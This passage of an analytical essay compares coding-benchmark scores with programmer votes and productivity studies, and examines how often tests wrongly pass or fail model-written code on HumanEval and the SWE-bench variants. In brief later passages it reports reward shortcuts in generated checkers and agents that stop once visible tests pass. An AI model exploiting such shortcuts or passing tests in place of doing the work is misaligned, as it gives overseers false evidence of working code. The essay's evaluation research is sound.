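This design's main strength is that people were choosing code they needed, in files they were already working on. But they chose before running it, in a median of 7 seconds, so a vote for a completion that looked right still counted if the code later failed. When users rejected both completions, the extension recorded no vote, so the ranking does not measure how often either one was good enough.

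DeepSeek Coder and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came top, with Mistral's coding model Codestral close behind. Llama 3.1 405B and 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, and GPT-4o followed with similar strengths. Users liked Qwen-2.5-Coder 32B and GPT-4o mini least.

Chi and colleagues compared this order with three benchmarks of Python tasks. The correlation was 0.10 with LiveBench, −0.15 with BigCodeBench and −0.10 with LiveCodeBench. They also compared it with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors send a request to two anonymous models and pick the better reply. The correlation was 0.62 with Chatbot Arena votes on coding requests and 0.48 with votes on all requests.

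Each leaderboard lacked at least one of the ten models, so four of the correlations use nine models and the one with BigCodeBench uses eight.

With only eight models, a single one can change the correlations considerably. Qwen-2.5-Coder tied for first on BigCodeBench and for last in the votes, and it accounts for nearly 40% of the squared rank differences. Leaving it out and re-ranking the other seven raises the correlation with BigCodeBench from −0.15 to about +0.13, with LiveBench from 0.10 to about 0.36, and with LiveCodeBench from −0.10 to about zero. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's coding votes hardly changes.

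Qwen's result may still be real. A model that does well on tests but badly with users is a reason to doubt that one can stand in for the other, and Chi and colleagues noticed that smaller models in general placed higher on benchmarks than with users. But the BigCodeBench figure is negative only because of one model, so it isn't evidence that better test scores go with less popular code.

The votes also reflect a specialised skill, filling gaps between existing lines of code, because the programmer's cursor was in the middle of a file in most requests. Many chat models are bad at this, mainly because they repeat neighbouring code or break the formatting. Llama 3.1 70B passed only 7.4% of gap-filling tests made from HumanEval problems. Chi and colleagues therefore told the models to repeat some of the surrounding code and then removed the overlap, which raised Llama's score to 49%.

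If this repair suited some models better than others, the votes would partly measure the repair. DeepSeek Coder can fill gaps without help, so Chi and colleagues tested it both with and without the repair. Its strength was 0.06 with the repair and 0.07 without it. The check collected few votes, so the 95% interval for the 0.06 runs from −0.04 to 0.15, but there is no sign of a large effect.

The gap-filling tests are unit tests of roughly the job that users wanted done. Ranking the nine models in that experiment by their best score after the repair gives a correlation with the votes of about 0.4, higher than for any of the three benchmarks. Nine models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result fits the explanation Chi and colleagues favour, that the benchmarks disagree with the votes because their tasks differ from what the users were doing.

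According to the study's appendix, users picked the top completion 86% of the time. Because the order was random, this habit doesn't favour any model, but it makes the votes less informative about the code. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that some votes go to the top completion whatever it contains, and the rest depend on the code and so split evenly between top and bottom. To reach 86%, the automatic votes would have to make up 72% of the total, leaving only 28% to help separate the models.

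The share of automatic votes is probably below 72%, because users took a median of 6 seconds to accept the top completion, which is long for a reflex, and 9 seconds to accept the bottom one. But automatic voting may help explain why the models' strengths are so close together, ranging from 0.07 for DeepSeek Coder to −0.15 for GPT-4o mini. With that gap, the most popular model would beat the least popular in only about 55% of votes. If 72% of votes were automatic, it would win about 70% of the rest.

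Users also tended to favour longer completions. Adjusting for length and speed changed the order of some models in the middle but not the tiers. Arena, which hosts the leaderboard, reported that users of the extension's code-editing feature tended to prefer shorter responses, so the effect of length may differ even within one tool.

### BigCodeArena: votes after running the code

Zhuo and colleagues designed BigCodeArena to show the two answers only after both models had finished writing and both programs had run, so that speed could not influence the votes. Voters could prefer either answer, call a tie, or reject both.

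The researchers also recruited 15 volunteers with programming experience and asked them to vary their requests and hold conversations of at least two exchanges. The ranking uses 4,731 votes, all from conversations of at least two exchanges in which code ran. Each of the ten models received at least 700 votes.

OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini ranked highest, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet close behind. GPT-4o, o1 and two Gemini 2.0 models ranked in the middle, and two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.3 70B came last. The order was much the same when the researchers counted only comparisons where both programs ran in the same kind of environment.

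The correlation was 0.43 with BigCodeBench, 0.68 with Chatbot Arena's coding votes, and 0.50 with WebDev Arena, where people vote on websites built with a single framework. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the weaker match with BigCodeBench to its restriction to Python.

The WebDev Arena figure helps interpret the other two. BigCodeArena and WebDev Arena both collect human votes on code that people have seen running, yet their rankings agreed barely better with each other than BigCodeArena's did with a set of unit tests. When Zhuo and colleagues used only BigCodeArena's votes on plain web pages, the correlation with WebDev Arena rose to 0.68. The kind of program people ask for may therefore affect the rankings as much as whether a person or a test judges the code.

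The high agreement between voting sites may also partly reflect biases their voters share. BigCodeArena grew out of Chatbot Arena and keeps its conversational format. If voters on both sites favor confident explanations, for example, their rankings will agree more closely whether or not the code is good.

To check the votes, Zhuo and colleagues randomly selected 470 of the conversations and gave them to two programmers with more than five years' experience. The programmers judged blind, ran every program, and had ten minutes for each comparison. One agreed with the original vote in 80.4% of cases and the other in 86.0%. They agreed with each other in 83.2% of cases.

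Some of this agreement would occur by chance, and the kappa statistic corrects for that:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The values were 0.61 for one expert against the original votes, 0.72 for the other, and 0.67 between the two experts. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 50%, so agreement among the voters and experts was roughly 60–70% of the way from chance to perfect.

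Ordinary votes thus matched an expert's opinion about as well as the other expert's did, which suggests that the voters were reliable. The two experienced programmers disagreed on one comparison in six, so no automatic score can agree with both of them every time. They mostly disagreed on pairs in which both programs worked but differed in input handling, error messages or the steps needed to use them, so an expert's choice depended on what they happened to try.

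Zhuo and colleagues recorded 5,557 sessions in which someone on the site used a running program's interface, and 72% lasted 30 seconds or less. Thirty seconds is long enough to see that a page is blank or a game won't start, but probably too short to find a calculation that goes wrong on unusual input. A thorough set of unit tests could well catch errors that these voters missed.

### What ten models can establish

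Correlations from so few models have wide margins of error. A common way to estimate them is Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which turns r into a number with a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For BigCodeBench and BigCodeArena, r = 0.43 gives z = 0.46. With ten models the standard error is 1/√7, or 0.38, so the 95% interval for z runs from −0.28 to 1.20. Converting the two ends back into correlations gives −0.27 and 0.83. The data are compatible with a strong link and also with none at all.

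The table uses the same calculation for all the main comparisons. For BigCodeArena, the calculation assumes that the other leaderboard covered all ten models. If any were missing, the intervals should be wider.

| Votes from | Compared with | Models | Rank correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Arena | LiveBench | 9 | 0.10 | −0.60 to 0.72 |
| Copilot Arena | BigCodeBench | 8 | −0.15 | −0.77 to 0.62 |
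| Copilot Arena | LiveCodeBench | 9 | −0.10 | −0.72 to 0.60 |
| Copilot Arena | Chatbot Arena, all votes | 9 | 0.48 | −0.27 to 0.87 |
| Copilot Arena | Chatbot Arena, coding votes | 9 | 0.62 | −0.08 to 0.91 |
| BigCodeArena | BigCodeBench | 10 | 0.43 | −0.27 to 0.83 |
| BigCodeArena | Chatbot Arena, coding votes | 10 | 0.68 | 0.09 to 0.92 |
| BigCodeArena | WebDev Arena | 10 | 0.50 | −0.19 to 0.86 |

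Only one interval excludes zero, and all the intervals overlap one another. Even the two most different correlations, −0.15 and 0.68, are about 1.7 standard errors apart if treated as independent. A study would need about 22 models to show that a correlation of 0.43 is above zero, and about 60 to show that 0.43 differs from 0.68.

The intervals are approximate and probably too narrow. The formula treats the models as independent draws from a larger population, but several belong to families, such as Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, and models in the same family tend to share strengths and weaknesses.

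In both studies, Chatbot Arena's coding votes matched the new votes better than any benchmark did, even though the studies covered largely different models. This is some evidence that votes in one setting predict votes in another better than unit tests do, but the size of the advantage is unknown.

Neither study reports a figure for HumanEval. Chi and colleagues considered only recent benchmarks that were still maintained. Both sets of votes also long predate the current models, since the newest model people voted on in either study dates from early 2025.

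### Close models and close votes

The choice of models affects a correlation as much as the number does. Suppose a model's benchmark score is the sum of its general coding ability and something peculiar to the benchmark, such as skill at short Python functions. Suppose its strength in the votes is the sum of the same ability and something peculiar to the votes, such as a pleasant style. If the two peculiar parts are unrelated and both have variance v, and ability has variance a across the models, then the ordinary correlation between the two scores is

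r = a / (a + v)

When ability varies a lot between the models, so that a is four times v, the correlation is 0.8. When a equals v it is 0.5, and when a is a quarter of v it is 0.2. These differences come only from the selection of models, since the tests and voters are the same in all three cases.

Both studies chose leading models, which probably differed little in quality. Adding a few weak models would very likely have raised the correlations without making the tests any better at separating the leaders. The low correlations are therefore compatible with tests being a good guide to large differences in quality. Tests are more reliable for judging whether models have improved over five years than for choosing between the two best current models.

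Copilot Arena's votes are precise enough to separate the top, middle and bottom groups of models clearly. The models' strengths span 0.22, and their 95% intervals extend about 0.03 either way. The order within the middle group means little, because its five models lie within 0.03 of one another. A benchmark that orders those five differently will correlate less well with the votes, even though the votes are too uncertain to establish which order is right.

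How many votes would settle such cases? Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simple rule. Let δ be the preferred model's share of the votes minus one half, after dropping ties. The number of votes needed is then roughly

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

In Lee's worked example, a model wins 56% of a pilot sample, which is 0.06 above an even split (δ = 0.06). A comparison needs about 731 votes to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed.

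Lee found that the votes split 60–40 or closer (a margin of 0.10 or less) in 41% of BigCodeArena's comparisons, compared with 14.2% in a collection of votes on AI-generated images. Even a 60–40 split needs about 263 votes to detect by this rule. BigCodeArena's ten models form 45 pairs, so its 4,731 votes average about 105 per pair, enough to detect a split of about 66–34 or wider.

The Bradley-Terry model combines evidence from all the pairs, which reduces this limit but cannot remove it. In Copilot Arena, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B differ in strength by 0.01, which corresponds to a win rate of 50.25%. Confirming that order would take more than 400,000 direct votes. Lee also shows that when the differences are small and spread across all kinds of request, distributing the votes differently among requests cannot make up for having too few.

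Lee advises reporting such comparisons as having too few votes, rather than concluding that the models are equally good. But if users split 51–49 between two models, someone who chooses the less popular one because a benchmark ranks it higher loses very little.

### RealHumanEval: faster work and disliked suggestions

All of these comparisons measure the tests against the votes. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead measured how quickly people finished programming tasks with help from different models. They could then compare both benchmark scores and signs of preference with the time saved.

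The study's 243 participants, 80% of them computer science students, each worked for 35 minutes in a web-based editor. Some had no model, and the others used one of seven, through either autocomplete suggestions or a chat window: the autocomplete and chat versions of CodeLlama 7B, CodeLlama 34B and GPT-3.5, and the chat model GPT-4o. The 17 tasks included algorithmic problems from HumanEval, exercises in rearranging tables of data, and changes to existing code. The models received a task's description only if the participant typed it in, much as in real use, where an assistant has no direct access to what its user intends.

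The table combines the autocomplete and chat versions of each model for time and helpfulness. People without a model averaged 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied from | Rated helpfulness (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama 34B | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

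The models rank in the same order by time saved as by HumanEval score, but the time savings aren't proportional to the differences in score. Among the chat versions, CodeLlama 34B scored 19% higher on HumanEval than the 7B model, and its users finished tasks 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama 34B, but its users were only 8.3% faster, with a 95% interval from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster. GPT-4o saved its users an average of 60 seconds compared with no model, and their times didn't differ significantly from those of people using the GPT-3.5 chat model.

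Only GPT-3.5 saved people a statistically significant amount of time compared with working without a model. No model significantly raised the number of tasks people completed, which Mozannar and colleagues think may be due to the short sessions. The design was also slightly inconsistent, because they added the GPT-4o group after that model came out and so did not randomly assign people to it alongside the other groups.

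The safest reading is that the model with the lowest HumanEval score helped people least, and that higher scores among the other models brought little further benefit that the study could detect. On algorithmic problems, the kind in HumanEval, people with a model took 11.4% longer than people without one. With a model, people took 26.3% less time on data tasks and 17.1% less on changes to existing code.

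The models ranked differently on signs of preference. CodeLlama 34B saved people more than a minute per task compared with having no model, yet they accepted its suggestions least often and rated it the least helpful of the three. They accepted its suggestions clearly less often than GPT-3.5's, but the differences from CodeLlama 7B and the differences in copying were small enough to be due to chance.

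The participants' comments suggest why they disliked it. Of those who used its autocomplete, 54% complained that it lacked context, for example by suggesting code in the wrong programming language, compared with 32% for CodeLlama 7B and 28% for GPT-3.5. The chat version took about 10 seconds to reply, twice as long as the other two. Both are reasonable things to dislike, but the model still saved time overall.

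Accepting a suggestion is a cruder sign of preference than choosing between two answers, and in RealHumanEval different people used different models. The result is still relevant to the voting studies, because people also vote in Copilot Arena by accepting a suggestion within a few seconds. Since programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly laid out in the file and then delete it, Mozannar and colleagues also checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Suggestions from CodeLlama 34B and GPT-3.5 stayed in the code more often than those from CodeLlama 7B, consistent with the time savings.

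A preference is itself a proxy for how useful the code turns out to be, and people usually express it before they can know. A low correlation between test scores and votes may mean that the tests don't measure something users care about, such as speed or readability, or that people voted without noticing a problem the tests catch, such as a bug that shows up only once the code is in a project.

RealHumanEval can't independently show which is more often the case, because it also used unit tests to decide when a task was finished. Programmers who finished quickly counted as productive even if their code was untidy. Its sessions also lasted 35 minutes, while much of the trouble bad code causes comes months later, when someone has to change it.

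Which measure to trust depends on the decision. A company choosing a model for an autocomplete tool has good reason to care about acceptance itself, because users who find the suggestions irritating will turn them off. A company that cares mainly about the finished software would learn more from how much of the accepted code users keep. Chi and colleagues list that kind of measurement among the extensions they would like to see.

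## Whether passing the tests means the code is right

Tests can accept wrong or incomplete code (false passes) or reject valid code (false fails). False passes raise a benchmark score and false fails lower it, so the two can partly cancel out. Both errors are common, and attempts to remove one often increase the other.

### An example of each error

HumanEval's problem 58 asks for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT wrote code that, in condensed form, did this:

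```python
def common(l1, l2):
    found = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(found))
```

The variable `found` already holds the right answer, but the last line turns it into a set, and Python's sets do not keep their elements in order. The standard version of Python places small whole numbers in a small set by their remainder on division by eight, so 2, 3 and 4 come out in order by luck. HumanEval's tests contain only cases where the order happens to be right. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) exposed the error by using [6, 8, 1] for both lists. The number 8 has remainder 0 and comes out first, so the function returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

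Tests can fail correct code, as one task in SWE-bench Verified shows. The task is to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, take account of type hints, which are notes about what kind of value a variable should hold. The project's developers did this partly by adding a function called `get_annotation`. Their tests import that function by name, although the task description never mentions it. If a model solves the problem but gives its function a different name, the tests stop with an import error before they check anything. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes many valid solutions failing in this way.

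Hidden tests can be fair. *Relic* (2026) distinguishes hidden test cases from hidden requirements. If a task asks for software that reads JSON and CSV files, it is fair to test it on a JSON file the model has never seen, but not on a YAML file, because the task didn't ask for YAML support.

### EvalPlus and the extra tests for HumanEval

Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, a program that generates extra tests, and used it to turn HumanEval into HumanEval+. EvalPlus first prompts ChatGPT with a task's reference solution and some existing test inputs to get more demanding ones. It then alters ChatGPT's roughly 30 inputs per task to make about 1,000 more, for example by adding one to a number, repeating part of a string, or removing an item from a list.

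Some altered inputs, such as a negative length, make no sense for the task, so for 83 of the 164 tasks the researchers wrote conditions that an input must meet. EvalPlus discards inputs that break them. It then runs the reference solution and the model's code on the same input and compares the results, so nobody has to work out the expected outputs by hand.

The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6, by the researchers' count, to 764. Across 26 models, scores fell relative to their original values by up to 19.3% at pass@1, 24.9% at pass@10 and 28.9% at pass@100. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of its passing answers was wrong. The falls are probably larger at higher k because a model with 100 attempts at a task it can't solve has more chances to produce a wrong program that passes the original tests.

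The rankings changed much less than the scores. The 26 models' single-answer scores on HumanEval and HumanEval+ have a rank correlation of about 0.99. The models that changed places already had close scores on HumanEval. Phind-CodeLlama, for example, was 1.9 points behind ChatGPT on HumanEval and 3.7 points ahead on HumanEval+. Since scores ranged from 2% to 88%, a high correlation was easy to reach. HumanEval's thin tests were good enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to order models within a few points of each other.

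Liu and colleagues also looked for smaller sets of tests that would work as well as the full set. About 11 tests per task were enough to match the full set's branch coverage, but they lowered GPT-4's score only to 86.0% and missed about four fifths of the wrong answers that the full set caught. About 14 tests per task, chosen because they had caught other models' wrong answers, lowered GPT-4's score to 78.7%. BigCodeBench could therefore have many false passes despite its high branch coverage.

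Liu and colleagues also found faults in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, including a date checker that rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets. None of HumanEval's original tests exposed that fault. The team rewrote all the reference solutions because EvalPlus would otherwise have marked correct programs as wrong when their output differed from that of a faulty solution.

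### Wrong patches that pass SWE-bench

A patch to an existing project can fix the reported bug and break something else. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied passing patches from three coding tools on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they made the original fix. When the researchers also ran the projects' other test files, 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

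They then looked for errors that the developers' tests would miss. Their tool, PatchDiff, gives a language model the passing patch and the developers' own, and prompts it to write tests that pass with one and fail with the other. It ran each test 20 times with each patch to exclude those with inconsistent results. It found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches.

One of these patches concerned sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, the library wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point. The tool's patch skipped the check in that mode, which stopped the false reports but also made the library accept points that really did have imaginary coordinates.

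A patch can behave differently from the developers' patch and still be correct, because an issue often leaves details open. Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected 77 of the differing patches and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, but could not settle the other 51. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated the tools' scores by a little over six percentage points. This estimate is cautious because it counts none of the 51 unsettled patches as wrong.

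Other studies of SWE-bench Verified give figures from 7.6% to 26.8%, largely because they count different things. *SWE-Proof* (2026) had an auditor search for any input on which a passing patch behaved differently from the reference, and overturned 26.8% of the passes. In *SWE-Bench+* (2024), Aleithan, Xue and colleagues manually checked GPT-4's accepted fixes and classed about 22% as incorrect or incomplete.

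*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter condition for overturning a pass. A test must check a requirement of the prompt, pass on the reference solution and fail on the model's answer. One AI agent lists the prompt's requirements, looks for ones the answer may violate, and writes the tests. A second agent then checks each test against the prompt and discards any that require more than the prompt does.

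One overturned answer was for a task that asked for code to let programmers assign values to a list in steps, including backwards. The model's code copied the values one at a time. This works when the values come from another list, which was the only case the official tests covered. If someone assigns the list [1, 2, 3] to itself backwards, the code overwrites the 3 before reading it and produces [1, 2, 1] instead of [3, 2, 1].

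| Study | Benchmark | Reason for overturning a pass | Share of passes overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | SWE-bench Verified | Fails the project's other tests | 7.8% |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | SWE-bench Verified | Behaves differently from the reference | 29.6% |
| *SWE-Proof* | SWE-bench Verified | Behaves differently from the reference | 26.8% |
| Yao and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | Violates a requirement in the prompt | 7.6% |
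| Yao and colleagues | SWE-Bench Pro | Violates a requirement in the prompt | 29.2% |
| Yao and colleagues | DeepSWE | Violates a requirement in the prompt | 43.5% |

Yao and colleagues audited answers from GPT-5.6 Sol with the same settings for both Verified and Pro, so the difference between 7.6% and 29.2% comes from the benchmarks. Pro's prompts list detailed requirements, which plausibly gives an answer more ways to fall short without failing a test. DeepSWE's tests were written from scratch to avoid the weak ones that come with existing projects, but it still had a higher rate than Pro. Its answers came from several models, however, so that difference may partly reflect the models.

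Across five benchmarks, Yao and colleagues overturned 34.4% of 4,487 passes, but this average mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied nearly two thirds of the answers. The count also depends on how strictly someone reads the prompt. In a simpler version of the audit, the researchers took tests that had exposed a fault in one answer and ran them on all the other answers to the same task. This overturned 1,863 passes on three benchmarks, but the full audit confirmed only 49% of these. They mainly blame prompts that don't make clear whether the model had to handle a particular case.

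### Valid fixes that fail SWE-bench

In February 2026 OpenAI reported how well its 2024 screening of SWE-bench Verified had worked. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks.

In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required code to match details of how the developers wrote their fix, as in the `get_annotation` case. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description left out. For instance, one developer fixed three separate problems with a sympy function in one pull request. The task description covers one of them, but the tests check all three. Another 5.1% of the tasks had miscellaneous faults.

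The 59.4% applies only to the hard tasks, so it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI called these extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or person. Yet Claude Fable 5 later solved 95% of SWE-bench Verified, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82. Models can guess some unstated details from a project's habits and may remember others, since OpenAI found that leading models could recite some of the original fixes. A faulty test can therefore still accept some valid answers, but it favours models that know or guess what the developers did.

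Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, searched the whole benchmark for such tests. They gave each task's description and tests to two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and asked whether every correct fix a competent developer might write would pass. They flagged a task when both models answered no.

Among tasks that people had already examined, the pair of models flagged 89% of those known to have over-strict tests and 4% of those known to be fine. On the full benchmarks, the pair flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. Correcting the Verified figure for the error rates measured on the examined tasks barely changes it, but those tasks were clear cases, and the models' accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown.

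On average, the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The flagged tasks could simply be harder. To check, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the test requirements that the task descriptions left open, and then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the requested change. They accepted a loosened test only if the unfixed code still failed it, the developers' fix passed it, and patches that had passed the original still passed.

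With the loosened tests, 61% of the failed patches passed. One flagged task requires that a date field not crash when someone enters an enormous year. The original tests also require it to return exactly "0-0-0", although the issue doesn't specify a return value.

Loosening a sound test also lets more patches pass. When the researchers required Claude to loosen tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of 417 failed patches passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches they inspected had missed a related case that the original test rightly covered, so the loosened tests were wrong to pass them. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of failed patches that were valid. But when Claude could leave tests unchanged and did not see the two models' reasons, it changed none of the unflagged tests, and 49% of the failed patches on flagged tasks still passed.

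If all the newly passing patches were valid, each of the 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks, with a median of 45, or nine percentage points. Yao and colleagues' figures imply an error of about six points in the other direction. Those figures come from a different system, but the two results together suggest that up to 15% of the verdicts on SWE-bench Verified could be wrong while the overall score is off by only about three points.

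Crediting the newly passing patches would also change the rank of 28 of the 30 submissions, by up to 10 places. Aggarwal and Hu also cite SWE-ABS, a project that instead made the tests stricter. Its tests rejected about 20% of the accepted patches from the top 30 submissions, and every submission changed rank. The original order clearly depends on how strict the tests are, though neither revised order is necessarily right, since each correction introduces errors of its own.

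### What a score of 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro can mean

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew the recommendation in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. By then, the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty, using the prompts, the tests and models' attempts. In one OpenAI review of those tasks, AI agents investigated each one inside its project, and a researcher then judged 200 to be broken (27.4%). In a separate review, five software engineers examined each task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%.

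The faults were of four main kinds:

- Overly strict tests require details of the code that the prompt doesn't mention.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests check and that a developer could not reasonably infer.
- Misleading prompts point the model towards behaviour that the tests reject.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete answer can pass.

Low-coverage tests cause false passes, and the other three faults mainly cause false fails. This distinction helps to interpret the model's score of 80.3%, or 587 tasks. The engineers judged 482 tasks sound, so passing all of those and no others would have given a score of 65.9%. The model therefore passed at least 105 tasks that the engineers judged broken.

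Some of those passes are easy to explain, because even an incomplete answer can pass low-coverage tests. The table assumes the model passed every sound task and every low-coverage one, and shows how many passes remain. It counts each task under its main fault.

| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Broken by low-coverage tests | 30 | 69 |
| Broken by other faults | 170 | 180 |
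| Highest possible score without passing tasks with other faults | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Further passes needed to reach 80.3% | 26 | 36 |

So the model passed at least 26 to 36 tasks where a valid answer could easily have failed. It may have guessed the missing details or had access to the original fix.

The same numbers leave the model's ability uncertain. If all 144 of its failures were valid answers to tasks with unfair tests or prompts, it really solved every task. If instead all its answers to the low-coverage tasks were incomplete, it really solved only 71% by the engineers' count, or 76% by the agents'. Both extremes are unlikely, but the audit's totals don't rule them out.

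Even 71% may be too high, because the calculation assumes that every pass on a sound task was correct. OpenAI reviewed in depth only the 286 tasks its filter had flagged. Because that filter works partly from failed attempts, it is probably better at catching tests that reject valid answers than tests that accept incomplete ones. If 29.2% of the passes were wrong, as Yao and colleagues found for GPT-5.6 Sol on this benchmark, the real figure would be about 57%.

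Dan and colleagues' repairs for SWE-Bench Pro V2 suggest that scores had been a good deal lower because tests failed correct answers. Of the 480 tasks they repaired or removed, 403 had faults that can make correct answers fail, and 56 had weak tests or prompts that gave away part of the solution. More than half of the 403 needed only changes to the grading files, such as running fewer unrelated tests, and may rarely have produced a wrong verdict. But 141 tasks had tests with unstated requirements. In one, a program had to report an application's name. Two AI agents returned "Sample.app", as the instructions implied, but the test expected "Sample".

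When the engineers rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution had to solve the task from the new text. The rewrite was kept only if the second engineer's code passed the hidden tests. This checks directly for false fails, and may be the best check available, because it shows whether a person can pass the tests from the instructions alone.

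V2 does less to prevent false passes. The team removed 33 tasks with insufficient tests, including one where a storage function that did nothing could pass, but they added only one new check to the tests they kept. Many of the incomplete answers that Yao and colleagues found would therefore probably still pass, and the top score of 99.4% shows only that the leading system nearly always passes the tests. The repaired instructions also give models more detail about what the tests check, which makes the tasks easier as well as fairer.

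### How reliable are tests written by models?

Models now write many of the tests used to judge other models. The usual first check on such a test is to run it on a reference solution, which should pass, and on the unchanged code, which should fail. This catches tests that crash or have the wrong expected output, but misses many other faults.

*ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a system that builds tasks for AI agents, along with programs that check the results. Over 1,451 rounds, execution checks rejected 349 candidates, and a reviewer that read the task and the checker rejected another 638 that had passed. In 323 rounds the checker didn't test what the task asked for, and in 255 it imposed a requirement the task never stated. The most common fault, in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that let an agent earn the reward without doing the work. Running the reference solution can't reveal such a shortcut,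 because the reference solves the task properly.

Reading the tests as well as running them helps, but a model usually does the reading, and it makes errors too. When Aggarwal and Hu used GPT-6.1 Sol alone, it wrongly flagged 18% of the tasks known to be fine, compared with 4% when Claude had to agree. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) used three models to judge whether task descriptions told an engineer enough to pass the hidden tests. The strictest model judged 21.5% of the descriptions inadequate, and the most lenient 10.6%.

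*Veritas* (2026) used an AI auditor to look for faults in the official checkers of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks. The auditor made 715 complaints that cited real code, but only 158 survived an independent attempt to refute them. Still, 27 of the 82 checkers accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. One checker passed a medical-style survival analysis after the auditor replaced the survival times with random numbers. A model's complaint about a test is a reason to look at the test, but it needs confirming with a program that the test judges wrongly.

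All these checks are harder without a reference solution, and developers who generate large amounts of training data often don't have one. Qwen's developers used a majority vote among generated solutions, which helps only to the extent that the solutions make different mistakes. Suppose five solutions each have a 70% chance of giving the right output for some input. If their errors are independent, at least three will be right about 84% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right only as often as a single solution, 70% of the time.

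Shared errors are especially likely when the same model writes both the code and the tests, because an agent that has misread the instructions will usually write tests that contain the same misreading. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) reports that agents typically stopped once the visible tests or their own tests passed. It also describes Claude Fable 5.1 building an engine that lays out web pages. The engine passed every test the model could see but gave the wrong size to floats, the boxes that text flows around. Only 2 of the visible tests covered float layout, compared with 22 of the hidden ones.

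## Whether code that works is code people would accept

Even a flawless test suite would show only that code works. The second premise is that working code is most of what people want. Developers also care whether code is readable, fits the rest of their project and follows their style instructions. Depending on the job, they may care how secure and fast it is, how a page looks, and how well the model explains its work. The tests in HumanEval, BigCodeBench and SWE-bench mostly don't measure these qualities.

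### Two patches with the same output

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark called FrontierCode to measure whether an open-source project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into it, would merge a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from a C++ project. The model must write a function called `LOG_WARNING` that sends a message, prefixed with "warning:", to standard error, the channel where programs report problems. It must then use the function for every warning in the project.

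Some of the warnings run over several lines. The project wants code like this, with the messages shortened here:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Other tools may need them.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote code like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other tools may need them.\n";
```

`std::cerr` is C++'s name for standard error, so both versions print the same text and would pass a test of the output. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the first version will send the whole warning there, while the second will send only its first line. FrontierCode treats this as a reason to reject the patch and gives it a score of zero.

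The instructions asked for the new function in every warning, and a developer comparing the two versions would have little reason to choose the second. Some reviewers would probably still accept it.

### How often maintainers accept patches that pass

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how maintainers judge patches written for SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest. Those projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

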